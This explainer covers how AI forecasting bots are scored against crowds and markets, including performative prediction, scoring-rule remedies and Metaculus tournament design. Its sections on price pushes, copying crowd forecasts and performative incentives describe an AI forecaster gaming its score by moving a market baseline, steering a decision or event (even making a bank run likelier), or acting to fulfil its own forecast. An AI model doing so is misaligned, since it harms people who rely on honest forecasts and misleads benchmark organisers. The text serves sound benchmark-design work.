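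Earlier field experiments found much shorter effects. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, Colin Camerer bet on racehorses in the 1990s and cancelled the bets about 12 minutes later, and their effect on the odds vanished within around 20 minutes. Races happen often and resolve quickly, so bettors may agree more about the right odds than traders do about a one-off political question.

These distortions are large enough to affect a relative score. Suppose a bot believes 60% when the price is 50 cents, which gives it an expected Brier lead of 0.01 over the market. If it first pushes the price down by 5 points, its lead rises to 0.0225. If about 2.8 points of that push remain after 60 days (half the gap that Rasooly and Rozzi measured), its lead is still 0.0164, which is 64% higher than without the push. In a Manifold market like theirs, a trade of $2 or less could produce that increase.

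The same result is a reason not to judge a trader's skill by later prices. Rasooly and Rozzi placed random orders, yet two months later prices were still higher on average where they had bought and lower where they had sold.

There is less evidence about how AI traders respond to a distorted price. Galanis started his markets at 30, 50 or 70 cents, regardless of the traders' clues. The starting price had no detectable effect on average, but it mattered in the hardest type of market, where each trader needed several steps of reasoning about what the others knew. AI traders may therefore correct a bad price when they can work out the right one, and otherwise leave it near where it started. The median market of the hardest type ended with a probability of only 50% on the correct answer, which would make a very weak baseline.

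Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated markets with a wealthy trader whose beliefs were biased. The trader could temporarily shift the price in proportion to its share of the market's capital, and the shift lasted longer when others copied and learned slowly. Whether a large AI fund could distort a major real-money market for long remains uncertain, because Rasooly and Rozzi didn't test markets of that size. They suspect that a shock of the same size might last longer there, since reversing it would cost more and other traders would think someone making a very expensive trade was better informed.

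### What AI traders have reported earning

According to a September 2026 report in the Hindustan Times, the forecasting company FutureSearch had grown a $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi, a large US prediction market, by 6% since June. FutureSearch bets when its AI disagrees with the market price. The report also said that a developer at Preseen, another AI forecasting company, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

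The newspaper didn't name a source for these figures, and they are best treated as self-reported. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reported similar claims he had heard directly from company founders. One said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25% and had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Alexander acknowledged that the results could be luck but said he believed the founders. Kalshi's records could confirm how much an account made, but they wouldn't show how much of its trading followed the AI's forecasts.

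The two Kalshi results also involve very different amounts of price impact. Growing from $35 to $1.94 million takes almost 16 doublings, and the first ten bring the account to only about $36,000. A trader with an account that small can often buy at close to the quoted price and reinvest everything. FutureSearch started with $100,000, so its orders were more likely to move prices from the beginning. Its lower percentage return therefore doesn't mean its forecasts were worse.

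Luck could explain a 6% gain. If FutureSearch had no skill and split its $100,000 into 100 equal, unrelated bets at 50 cents, it would have had about a 30% chance of gaining at least 6% before fees. Luck could matter more or less than this, depending on the actual number and size of its bets. The change in portfolio value may also include open positions, which can look profitable for the reason given above.

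Luck is a less convincing explanation for a 55,000-fold gain, but people are also much more likely to report such a gain than the losses of others who tried something similar. A fair assessment would need all the accounts a company had run, including closed ones, with every trade and the price before each one.

Even a verified profit doesn't measure average forecasting accuracy. A trader chooses which questions to bet on and how much to bet, so a bot could make ordinary forecasts on most questions and still profit from a few badly mispriced contracts. A forecaster in a tournament needs to do well on many questions that someone else has chosen. Preseen finished outside the top five in Metaculus' summer 2026 tournament, despite its developer's reported trading success.

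### Arbitrage bots and AI forecasters

A bot can profit from trading without forecasting. Suppose one site sells "yes" for 46 cents and another sells "no" on the same question for 50 cents. A bot that buys both pays 96 cents and receives $1 whatever happens, assuming the sites resolve the question the same way. Making that 4 cents takes speed but no estimate of the question's probability, so the bot's profits don't show whether it could beat a crowd of forecasters.

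If an AI forecaster pushes up a contract's price on one site, arbitrage bots have a reason to buy the contract on other sites where it is still cheap. The AI's orders may therefore move the baseline price even if the organiser takes it from a site where the AI has never traded. Arbitrage can also pull a manipulated price back towards the prices elsewhere.

Rasooly and Rozzi say that bots account for "a large portion" of trading on Manifold, and describe them as programs that try to exploit inefficiencies. They give no percentage, and Manifold's markets are unusually small, so their description is weak evidence of the share of automated trading on Kalshi or Polymarket. Even an exact share of trading volume wouldn't show how much AI forecasts influence prices, because an arbitrage bot can trade thousands of times without forecasting the event, and one large order based on an AI's forecast can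 move a price by several points.

That influence may grow as it becomes easier to let an AI trade. Galanis notes that Robinhood, a large US retail trading platform, announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts. To tell whether a bot has affected its own baseline, an organiser will then need to know which accounts traded on the bot's forecasts, as well as which trades the bot made.

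## Influencing the baseline and influencing the outcome

So far, the bot's forecasts and trades have moved the crowd forecast or the market price, but not the chance of the event itself. Some forecasts do change that chance. If a well-known bot gives the bill a 90% chance of passing, some undecided lawmakers may back it to be on the winning side.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls forecasts performative when they influence the outcome they predict. In the paper's example, a bank charges a loan applicant a higher interest rate because its model predicts a high risk of default, and the higher payments make default more likely.

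### The two channels

Let q(p) be the probability of the event if the bot reports p, and let m(p) be the baseline. Under the Brier score, the bot's expected reward for beating the baseline is

(m(p) − q(p))² − (p − q(p))²

A report acts through the baseline channel if it changes m, and through the outcome channel if it changes q.

A forecast can influence the baseline, the outcome, or both. A bot that forecasts tomorrow's rain in a crowd of ten changes the crowd average but not the weather. If a bank compares its model with last year's default rate, the model can't change that baseline, but its predictions still affect who defaults. If a widely followed bot predicts a bank run, it may influence both, as traders push up the price of a contract on the run while customers withdraw their money.

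### Working through the outcome channel

Suppose the bill's chance of passing is 0.45 + 0.3p, where p is the bot's forecast, so raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the chance by three. (The numbers are invented, and the calculations about the bill follow from the scoring rules.) An honest forecast has to match the probability that results from publishing it. Such a forecast is called a fixed point, and solving p = 0.45 + 0.3p puts it at 0.45/0.7, or about 64.3%.

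The table shows what happens at several reports. The last column uses a crowd forecast that the organiser froze at 30%.

| Report | Resulting chance of passing | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected lead over the frozen crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 0.2500 | 0.0800 |
| 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.2296 | 0.1176 |
| 75% | 67.5% | 0.2250 | 0.1350 |
| 90% | 72.0% | 0.2340 | 0.1440 |
| 100% | 75.0% | 0.2500 | 0.1400 |

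If the organiser uses the Brier score alone, the bot does best by reporting 75%, although the bill then has only a 67.5% chance of passing. The expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the forecast and q is the bill's chance of passing. When the forecast couldn't affect the event, the forecaster had no control over the second term. Now the bot can shrink that term by making the outcome more predictable, which lowers its expected score by more than the small error in its forecast raises it.

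Subtracting a baseline removes q(1 − q) from the expected reward but doesn't make the bot honest. When the baseline is the crowd's forecast frozen at 30%, the bot's best report rises to 90%. That report gives the bot a worse Brier score than an honest one would, but it worsens the crowd's score by more, from 0.347 to 0.378, because it makes the bill more likely to pass. Freezing the baseline stops the bot from changing the crowd's forecast, but the bot can still change that forecast's error by influencing the outcome.

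Let f be the fixed point, c the frozen baseline and s the number of points by which the event's probability moves for each point in the report. When s is below one half and the answer lies between 0 and 1, the best report is

p* = f + s(f − c)/(1 − 2s)

Here the bot exaggerates its disagreement with the crowd, whereas a bot averaged into its own baseline moves its forecast towards the crowd. If the frozen crowd forecast were 80%, the best report would fall to 52.5%, and the bill's chance would fall to about 60.8%. A fixed baseline of 50% gives the same best report as the Brier score alone, because that baseline scores 0.25 whatever happens. If the frozen crowd forecast is already at the fixed point, the bot can do no better than agree with it.

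The log score produces the same pattern in this case, but with smaller distortions because it penalizes misses more severely near 100%. The best report is about 72.6% without a crowd baseline and about 80% against a crowd frozen at 30%.

### When both channels are open

Now suppose the organiser includes the bot's forecast in the crowd average, with weight w, and the bill still responds to it. Half the slope of the bot's expected reward is

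(q − p) + w(m − q) + s(p − m)

The first term rewards the bot for moving its report towards the bill's true chance. The second rewards it for keeping the crowd average away from that chance, and the third for moving the chance itself away from the crowd average. When the others average 30%, the second term pulls the report down and the third pushes it up. Setting the sum to zero gives

p* = f + (w − s)(c − f)/(1 + w − 2s)

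| Own weight in the baseline | Best report | Resulting chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 72.0% |
| 10% | 78.0% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| 50% | 56.7% | 62.0% |

The two incentives cancel when w equals s. An organiser couldn't use this as a remedy without knowing how strongly each event responds to the forecast. But it shows that leaving the bot out of its own baseline can make its forecast less honest. In a crowd of ten, leaving it out would raise the best report from 78% to 90%.

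For most tournament questions, s is probably tiny. If it were 0.01 in this example and the fixed point stayed at 64.3%, a bot outside the baseline would do best by exaggerating its forecast by about a third of a percentage point. The problem is more serious when many people act on the forecast, especially if their actions can determine whether the event happens.

### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

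Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two standards for a predictive model. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest expected loss once its effect on the world is included. A *performatively stable* model has the lowest expected loss on the data it produces, treating those data as fixed. Their example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With their parameters μ and ε set to 0.1 and 0.3, one side of that example matches the bill, with a stable forecast of 64.3% and an optimal forecast of 75%.

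Retraining can lead to the stable forecast. Suppose a developer starts with a forecast of 50%, observes how often similar bills pass, and retrains the model to predict that frequency. The forecast moves to 60%, then 63%, 63.9% and 64.2%, and each round removes 70% of the remaining error. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (meaning curved enough to have one clear minimum) and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge.

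Decisions based on a threshold can break the last condition. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that sudden jumps in the data are common when people act only if a prediction crosses a threshold. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever a forecast gives more than a 50% chance of a large outbreak, and that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Any forecast above 50% then prevents the outbreak and any other forecast allows it, so no single probability is correct.

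Even a stable forecaster with a good record may have shaped the events it predicted. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one whose optimality can't be refuted with the data it induces. If a bot's 90% forecasts cause the predicted events to happen 90% of the time, its calibration chart will look perfect.

### Scoring rules that try to restore honesty

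Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, tested whether penalties for misreporting could restore honesty. In his drift model, the event's probability moves part of the way towards the forecast, as with the bill. An auditor imposes an expected penalty that grows with the distance between the forecast and the original probability (64.3% for the bill). Chan proves that under any strictly proper score, however large the penalty, reporting the original probability is optimal only if that probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. By his formula for the Brier score, an expected penalty equal to the squared distance would lower the best report for the bill from 75% to 67.3%. Larger penalties would bring it closer to 64.3% without reaching it.

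In his second model, confident forecasts make the predicted outcome less likely. If a forecaster says a candidate is almost certain to win, some of the candidate's supporters may stay home. Suppose the candidate's original chance of winning is 80%. In Chan's model, a forecast of 80% lowers it to 69.2%, and the fixed point is about 73.4%. Without audits, the forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting about 68.1%, which leaves the candidate with a 76.0% chance. She still benefits from making the election more predictable, but here she does that by reporting a less confident forecast.

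Chan therefore suggests giving a constant score and relying entirely on the audit. The forecaster then has no reason to influence the event and does best by reporting the original probability. But the auditor needs some idea of that probability, and Chan doubts that anyone knows how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. In the election example, the report would also be wrong about the election that followed it.

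*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines instead when a forecaster will report a fixed point. It shows that every strictly proper rule fails to ensure this in some cases, even if there is only one fixed point and the probability moves less than the forecast does. If the response varies smoothly and has no special structure, the report with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. For the Brier score on a yes-or-no question, the gap between that report and the resulting probability is at most s times the report's distance from 50%. In the bill example, the gap is 7.5 points, which equals this limit.

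For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can make the gap as small as the organiser wants, if there is a known limit on how strongly the event responds to the forecast. The rule makes accuracy exponentially more valuable as the forecast rises, so the forecaster loses more by misreporting than it gains by changing the event. With s at 0.3, keeping the best report within one point of the resulting probability would require a rule that penalises a small error near 67% about 150 times as heavily as the same error near 50%. Keeping it within a tenth of a point would require a ratio of more than a billion trillion.

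Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. They point out that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. An AI trained on such a rule might learn to forecast badly where the stakes are low.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small for every possible response of a given strength. The forecaster can shift probability between outcomes in a direction that loses her little accuracy, and the shift may make the outcome more predictable. When influence is weak, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to its strength. A better formula alone is therefore not enough for a relative score on a question with several candidates or price ranges.

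Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random linear responses with five outcomes under the Brier score. The average Euclidean distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. This distance depended more on the position of the fixed point than on the strength of the forecaster's influence. Because the responses were random, the simulation doesn't show how far real forecasts would be distorted.

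### Events with several fixed points

An honest forecaster can still choose which event to bring about. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw more money when the forecast is high, and their response has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%, so the AI can honestly forecast any of them.

Under the Brier score, honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.24 for 60%. Scoring against a crowd can make one extreme more rewarding than the other. If the organiser froze the crowd's forecast at 30%, the AI's expected lead would be 0.04 with an honest forecast of 10% and 0.36 with an honest forecast of 90%. The AI would gain nine times as much by making a bank run likely as by making one unlikely, and a check for misreporting would find nothing wrong because the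 forecast would be honest in both cases.

Retraining would also end at one of the two extremes in this example, depending on the starting forecast. A forecast that starts just below 60% drifts down to 10%, and one that starts just above 60% drifts up to 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than choosing a fixed point based on its score, because the AI isn't optimising the choice for any goal. But that doesn't help much if the starting forecast is 65%, since it would still drift up to 90%.

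The training method determines which incentive a model learns. If the trainer adjusts each forecast towards the observed outcomes while treating the probabilities of those outcomes as fixed, the model forecasting the bill learns to report 64.3%. If the trainer publishes different forecasts, lets each affect a bill and reinforces the ones that score well, the model learns to report 75%. REINFORCE and other policy-gradient methods work the second way when the sampled forecasts are published. When a trainer scores several private answers to a question that has already resolved, the answers cannot have changed the outcome.

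Training only on past questions doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore its influence later. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) points out that once a model knows people will act on its forecasts, it might search for the forecast with the best expected score. Developers could also unintentionally select for influence by keeping the systems that score best.

### Small traders

A trader with a small share of a market's capital has little influence on the event. Oesterheld and colleagues model a market forecast as the average of its traders' reports, weighted by capital. If the event's probability rises by 0.3 percentage points for each one-point rise in this average (s = 0.3), a trader with 1% of the capital does best under the Brier score by reporting within 0.15 percentage points of the event's probability. If every trader is this small, the market forecast is also close to a fixed point.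 One large trader can distort the market forecast even while the small traders' reports stay accurate.

They add that subtracting another trader's score, as Hanson's market scoring rule does, doesn't change the traders' incentives. This isn't generally true when a trader can influence the outcome. In the bill example, subtracting the score of a 30% forecast raised the best report from 75% to 90%. Their conclusion about small traders still holds, because subtracting another forecast's score only raises the limit for a trader with 1% of the capital from 0.15 to 0.3 points.

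### Conditional forecasts

A forecast usually affects an event by changing what someone does, so a forecaster can avoid the circularity by giving a separate forecast for each action that person might take. In the outbreak example, she can say that a large outbreak is certain without social distancing and impossible with it. Both statements remain correct whatever the officials decide.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows when a conditional forecast can be correct even though publishing it may affect the event. The conditions in the forecast must capture every route by which publishing it could affect the event, and nothing else may link the forecast to the event. In an epidemic forecast, for example, the conditions "with distancing" and "without distancing" are not enough if the forecast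 also frightens people into staying at home. If an analyst knows only which factors influence which others, and not how strongly, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only when these requirements are met.

A forecaster who knows the correct conditional probabilities can still have an incentive to misreport them. Suppose a company wants a project to succeed and asks a forecaster about two plans. Plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has a 25% chance. If she reports both honestly, the company chooses A and her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she says that A has only a 20% chance, the company chooses B and her expected score improves to 0.1875, while her false forecast about A is never tested because the company doesn't try it. Boeken and colleagues adapted this example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm.

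A crowd baseline changes which plan she prefers. Suppose the organiser has frozen the crowd's forecasts at 50% for A and 60% for B. She expects no lead over the crowd if the company chooses A, but a lead of 0.1225 if it chooses B. Here she steers the company towards the plan the crowd has misjudged more, which needn't be the more predictable one.

Hanson introduced the term "decision market" for a market whose conditional forecasts guide a choice. As Wang and Pfeiffer describe it, it has one set of prices for each possible action and a decision rule that uses those prices to choose an action. A rule that always picks the action with the best forecast can reward misreporting, whichever proper score the market uses.

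In 2011, Chen, Kash and colleagues proposed choosing at random and giving more weight to the scores of unlikely choices. Suppose the company picks the better-looking plan with 90% probability and the other with 10%. It divides the forecaster's score by 0.9 if it picks the first and by 0.1 if it picks the second. Her expected reward is then the sum of her expected scores on both plans, whichever one looks better, so she can't gain by steering the choice. But the company must sometimes choose the plan it thinks is worse, which lowers its chance of success from 50% to 47.5% with honest forecasts.

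*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes a way to avoid having to choose actions partly at random. Experts forecast observable proxies for each action's consequences, and the organiser bases their scores on the proxies instead of on the chosen action. The organiser can then always choose the action that looks best, but it must be able to observe the proxies whichever action it takes.

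Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee correct conditional forecasts if the forecast might affect the choice of action at all. One of their two alternatives applies when the decision-maker always picks the action with the highest expected benefit. The organiser can then pay the forecaster mainly according to the resulting benefit, plus a small amount for accuracy. In the company's case, it could pay 1 for success and 0 for failure, plus 0.2 × (1 − squared error). An honest forecaster expects 0.65, while one who steers the company to plan B expects 0.4125. The accuracy payment must be small compared with the difference in expected benefit between the actions, so the organiser needs to know roughly how large that difference is.

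The other option is to estimate how far a forecast was from the probability it produced. For yes-or-no outcomes, the organiser applies the same forecast to several similar cases, squares the difference between the forecast and the observed frequency, and subtracts a correction for chance variation. Suppose a bank forecasts a 30% default rate for ten similar loans and four default. The squared difference is 0.01 and the correction is 0.4 × 0.6/9, or about 0.027, so the estimate is −0.017. A single estimate can be negative, but the estimates are right on average, and their expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the probability it produces.

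For the bill, this method would measure (p − q)² without rewarding the bot for making q more extreme or the crowd more wrong. But it needs at least two comparable cases for each action, and a one-off vote in parliament is only one case.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution also uses conditional forecasts, but with at least two forecasters. Each forecaster's reward is her proper score minus the average of her rivals' scores, as with Metaculus' Peer score, so the rewards add up to zero.

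Suppose two forecasters both know the true chances for the company's plans, 50% for A and 25% for B. The company takes the more favourable forecast for each plan and picks the plan with the higher one. If both forecasters are honest, it chooses A and each forecaster expects a score of zero. If one of them says 20% for A, the company still uses the other's 50% and chooses A, and the forecaster who lied expects to lose by 0.09.

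If both forecasters say 20% for A, the company chooses B and neither has a lead. But either one could report 50% for A instead, which would make the company choose A and give her an expected lead of 0.09, so the shared lie is unstable. Because both forecasters know the truth, choosing a more predictable plan improves their scores equally and neither gains an advantage.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium under this rule, the company chooses the best action and the forecasters report honestly about it. They have no incentive to lie about the other actions, but doing so wouldn't necessarily lower their scores. He also shows that only zero-sum scoring can achieve this without treating some outcomes as better than others. Averaging the forecasts for each action also works with two forecasters, as long as the company's preferences meet a standard consistency condition. With three or more,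 the same guarantee requires that groups of forecasters can coordinate when this would benefit every member of the group.

The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities and that nobody can gain by changing only her own forecast. Suppose instead that a company averages two forecasts, and only the first forecaster knows that the true probabilities are 50% for A and 25% for B. The second correctly gives A 50% but mistakenly gives B 40%. If the first reports 10% for A and 25% for B, the averages are 30% and 32.5%, so the company chooses B and she expects to beat her rival by 0.0225. If she reported honestly, the company would choose A and her expected lead would be zero.

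The bill example depends on the same assumption. If the bot's only rival knows as much as it does and the organiser compares their Brier scores, the only equilibrium is for both to report 64.3%. Against a rival who always reports 30%, the bot does best by reporting 90%. These comparisons are meant to identify bots that know more than the human crowd, and those bots also have the strongest incentive to influence the event.

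Hudson tested the idea on small models in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated user chose among the actions, and training deliberately rewarded the models for influencing that choice. Without zero-sum scoring, their accuracy on the chosen actions rose, but their accuracy across all actions improved early on and then fell sharply. The user's benefit stopped rising at the same point. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the user's benefit kept improving.

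In a second experiment, zero-sum training also removed manipulation that models had already learned. It removed more, and did so faster, when the two competing forecasts came from slightly different versions of the same model than when they were identical. This is some evidence that the method still works when forecasters disagree slightly. But both versions had learned from the same data, so the result is weaker evidence about a contest between a well-informed bot and people who have never seen its sources.

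The rivals' forecasts also have to stay fixed when a forecaster changes hers, but on a live platform the rivals may copy her or believe her misleading comments. Zero-sum scoring can therefore remove the incentive to influence the outcome but create an incentive to influence the baseline, which didn't exist when the company judged one forecaster by her Brier score alone.

An organiser could limit this by having the forecasters submit at the same time without seeing each other's reports. The organiser could also give them the same evidence, which would bring them closer to Hudson's assumption of equal knowledge. But sharing all the evidence would remove much of the reason for consulting several independent forecasters.

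### Which remedies act on which channel

| Remedy | Baseline channel | Outcome channel |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the forecaster out of her own baseline | Stops direct influence, but not copying | Doesn't help and can increase exaggeration |
| Freeze the baseline before her first forecast | Stops direct influence and copying | She can still gain by making the frozen forecast wrong |
| Use a fixed 50% baseline | Stops all influence | She can still gain by making the event more predictable |
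| Ask for a forecast for each possible action | No effect | Makes correct forecasts possible, but she can still steer the choice |
| Choose actions at random and reweight the scores | No effect | Removes the reward for steering the choice |
| Score her against equally informed rivals | Rewards her for misleading rivals | Removes the reward for steering in equilibrium |
| Keep her forecast secret until the question resolves | Stops copying, but not direct influence | Stops the forecast from changing the event |

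Keeping the AI's forecast secret is the simplest way to limit its influence on both the baseline and the outcome. A leave-one-out baseline, which excludes the AI's own forecast, removes the remaining direct influence on the baseline. Secrecy suits a benchmark, where the organiser only wants to measure accuracy, but a company can't use a secret forecast to choose between two plans. Secrecy also works only if the forecaster has no other way to affect the event. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) mentions earlier work on experts who can act to change the probabilities after they report. An AI agent that forecasts whether a software project will ship on time, and also writes some of the code, could make its forecast come true even if nobody reads it.

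## Hidden crowd forecasts and frozen snapshots

Metaculus controls the timing of its bot tournaments to stop bots and people from copying each other. It hides each group's forecasts from the other and counts only the forecasts standing when a question closes. An organiser can also freeze the baseline by recording a crowd forecast or market price at a set moment and ignoring later changes. The expected scores in the examples below are calculated from the scoring rules, not measured on a platform.

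### One question in the spring 2026 tournament

According to Metaculus, a typical question in the spring 2026 tournament asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter. If it was one of the 99 scored questions that ten Pro forecasters also answered, the Pros saw it first, in a private tournament, and had three days to forecast. They could see each other's forecasts and discuss the question in the comments.

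Metaculus opened the question to the bots for the last hour and a half of those three days. A bot received the question, some background and the rules for deciding the answer, and it could search for news. Neither the bots nor the Pros could see the other group's forecasts. Metaculus scored the forecasts standing when the question closed. Half an hour after the close, it opened the next question to the bots.

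Metaculus then combined the ten Pros into one team and ten leading bots into another. For each team, it took the median forecast on yes-or-no questions and the average distribution on numeric ones. The head-to-head score compares only these two team forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural log of the ratio of the probability it gave the actual outcome to the probability the Pro team gave it. With the bots at 60% and the Pros at 75%, the bots score −22.3 if the event happens and +47.0 if it doesn't.

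This comparison gives the same protection as a leave-one-out baseline, because neither team's forecast is part of the other's. Metaculus also chose the ten bots by their scores on questions the Pros did not answer. Choosing them by their scores on the shared questions would have favoured bots that were lucky on those questions.

The two groups still had different advantages. A Pro who answered on the first day and never came back was scored on information almost three days old, while no bot's forecast was more than an hour and a half old. But the Pros had far more time and could learn from each other before the deadline.

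### How the design changed after 2024

The first tournament, in the third quarter of 2024, gave bots much longer to forecast. Metaculus opened five to ten yes-or-no questions at 10:30 each morning, New York time, and closed them 24 hours later. Only bots could enter, and open questions showed no Community Prediction, according to Metaculus' *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*.

| Tournament | Time for bots | Time for human forecasters |
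|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 24 hours | Usually 1 to 3 days |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 2 hours | 2 days |
| Spring 2026 | 1.5 hours | 3 days |

The change began in January 2025, when Metaculus ran unscored practice questions that opened every hour so that developers could prepare their bots for the new structure. By the second quarter, Metaculus was releasing about 50 questions a week, one every two hours. It said this schedule made bots forecast at all hours.

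Shorter windows also give the bots more equal access to news. In 2024, one bot could answer at 10:35 in the morning while another waited until just before the deadline the next day. Only the last forecast counted, so the second bot lost nothing by waiting and gained almost a day of extra news. In 2026, a bot could gain at most an hour and a half by waiting.

Some 2024 questions appeared more than once, and other forecasters' answers to the earlier version were public by the time a question was repeated. Metaculus proposed giving a question half its normal weight the second time it appeared, a third the next time, and so on, partly because bots could copy the earlier forecasts and partly because the outcomes were related.

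#### Matching questions with the human crowd

To compare bots with its ordinary users, Metaculus copied questions from the Quarterly Cup, a tournament on its main site. In 2024 it asked the bots these questions before it revealed the Community Prediction. The Pros answered them in a private project, also before the reveal. Metaculus then compared everyone's forecasts as they stood at the reveal.

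Wilson and Bash describe how Metaculus did this in early 2025. They took each Cup participant's last forecast before the reveal and weighted them all equally, unlike the Community Prediction. The bots therefore had no published crowd forecast to copy, and the crowd couldn't revise its answers afterwards. Only 27 of the bot tournament's 424 questions fitted this design.

Metaculus planned to link the two sites more closely in spring 2026. In *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*, it told developers that most questions would come from the regular question feed, so that it could compare bots with the Community Prediction. For the summer, it announced a mix of custom questions and questions from the main site. A question shared with the main site gives a clean comparison only if the bots' version closes before the main site reveals its crowd forecast.

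### Hidden periods on the main site

Metaculus also hides the Community Prediction from people at the start of many tournament questions. One example is Metaculus' *What will be the score ratio of the highest performing bot* (2025), a question about that summer's Metaculus Cup. It opened on 23 June, had its spot scoring time on 28 June and closed on 23 August. Metaculus normally reveals the Community Prediction at the spot scoring time, so it was probably hidden for the first 5 of the question's 61 days.

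Copying is easy after the reveal, and it scores well. The Community Prediction has an average Peer score of 14.8 and has ranked in the top ten on the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. A forecaster who ignored the question during the five-day hidden period and then copied the crowd for the remaining 56 days would earn about 13.6 points, only 8% less than the crowd's score, assuming the crowd did equally well throughout.

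A spot score at the reveal is much harder to earn by copying the crowd, because a forecaster would have to forecast before she could see it. For scores averaged over time, Metaculus has a milder option, which is to make the hidden period count for a larger share of a forecaster's coverage, the proportion of the question's life for which she had a forecast standing. Metaculus calls this share the Hidden Period Coverage Weight and says it can be 50% or even 100%.

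The hidden-period weight mattered a great deal under Metaculus' old exponential prize rule, which measured participation by coverage. Someone who copied the median had a total score of about zero, but the exponential of zero is one, so she still received a share of the prize pool in proportion to her coverage. On a question with the dates above, someone who started copying the median as soon as it was revealed would have had 92% coverage. A hidden-period weight of 50% would have cut that to 50%, and a weight of 100% would have cut it to zero.

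#### The complaint about copied points

In 2023, a reader asked Metaculus whether someone could collect "endless baseline points" by repeating the crowd forecast on every question. The complaint was about the chance-baseline score, which Metaculus adds up over all of a user's questions. The average score on yes-or-no questions was +13, so a copier who only matched that average would collect 13,000 points from 1,000 questions.

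Metaculus agreed that copying the Community Prediction at all times would earn a high total. It pointed to the periods when the crowd forecast is hidden, and also suggested a leaderboard that would calculate Peer scores from each person's last forecast before the crowd forecast appears. This would reward judgement without requiring people to follow the news constantly, and wouldn't reward them for searching the site for stale crowd forecasts. The bot tournaments already score forecasts in much this way.

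Taking a snapshot of the entrants' forecasts doesn't by itself prevent copying. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026), which is open to bots, the forecasts in place at 11:59 pm Pacific time on 17 January determine the rankings and who wins the $10,000 in prizes. Later updates affect only the site's leaderboards. If entrants in such a contest can see the crowd forecast before the deadline, they can wait until the last minute and copy it.

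### Freezing a market price

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes about half of its questions from Manifold, Polymarket, Metaculus and RAND's forecasting platform, according to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026). The other half are about data series such as share prices and economic statistics. For each question from a market or forecasting platform, ForecastBench records the current price or crowd forecast when it fixes the question set, before forecasts are due. It has tested models with and without this frozen value in the prompt.

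Whether a model was shown the frozen price affects what its score measures. A model that sees the price and repeats it has a relative score of exactly zero against that price, but its raw Brier score is as good as the market's was on that date. A good raw score from a model that saw the price may therefore come mostly from the traders' skill. A model that wasn't shown the price had to produce its forecast some other way, though it may have found a similar price if it could search the web.

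The date of the freeze also matters, because a system can beat an old price by copying a newer one. Suppose ForecastBench records a price of 50%, news then moves the live price to 60%, and 60% is the correct probability. A system that copies the live price on the day forecasts are due beats the frozen price by an expected 0.01 in Brier score. ForecastBench's baseline models run without news, so they can't do this, but a system with web search could.

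The Alpha measure, which compares a model's forecast with the market price at the submission deadline, has the opposite problem. If a model submits its forecast two days early, Alpha compares that forecast with a price that includes two more days of news.

Between 15 and 26 August 2025, the developers of AIA Forecaster also compared it with the market consensus on 64 open markets. To interpret such a test, readers need to know whether the market price comes from before or after each forecast, and whether the system could look up that price.

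| Comparison | What the organiser freezes | When | What the AI sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots and Pros, spring 2026 | Forecasts of the Pros | When the question closes | None of the Pros' forecasts |
| Bots and the Quarterly Cup crowd, early 2025 | Each participant's last forecast | When Metaculus reveals the crowd forecast | No crowd forecast |
| ForecastBench's market questions | Market price or crowd forecast | When it fixes the question set | The frozen value in some runs |

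The standard prompt for FutureEval's continuous model leaderboard includes a news summary but has no field for the crowd forecast. The human baselines on the leaderboard's chart are running averages over all the questions that both people and bots have answered. Metaculus notes that these baselines may move as it adds data, so the gap between an older model and the human crowd can change even after the model has stopped forecasting.

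### Influence that survives a freeze

Hiding a crowd forecast stops bots from copying it, and freezing a baseline stops them from influencing it later, but neither removes any influence they already had.

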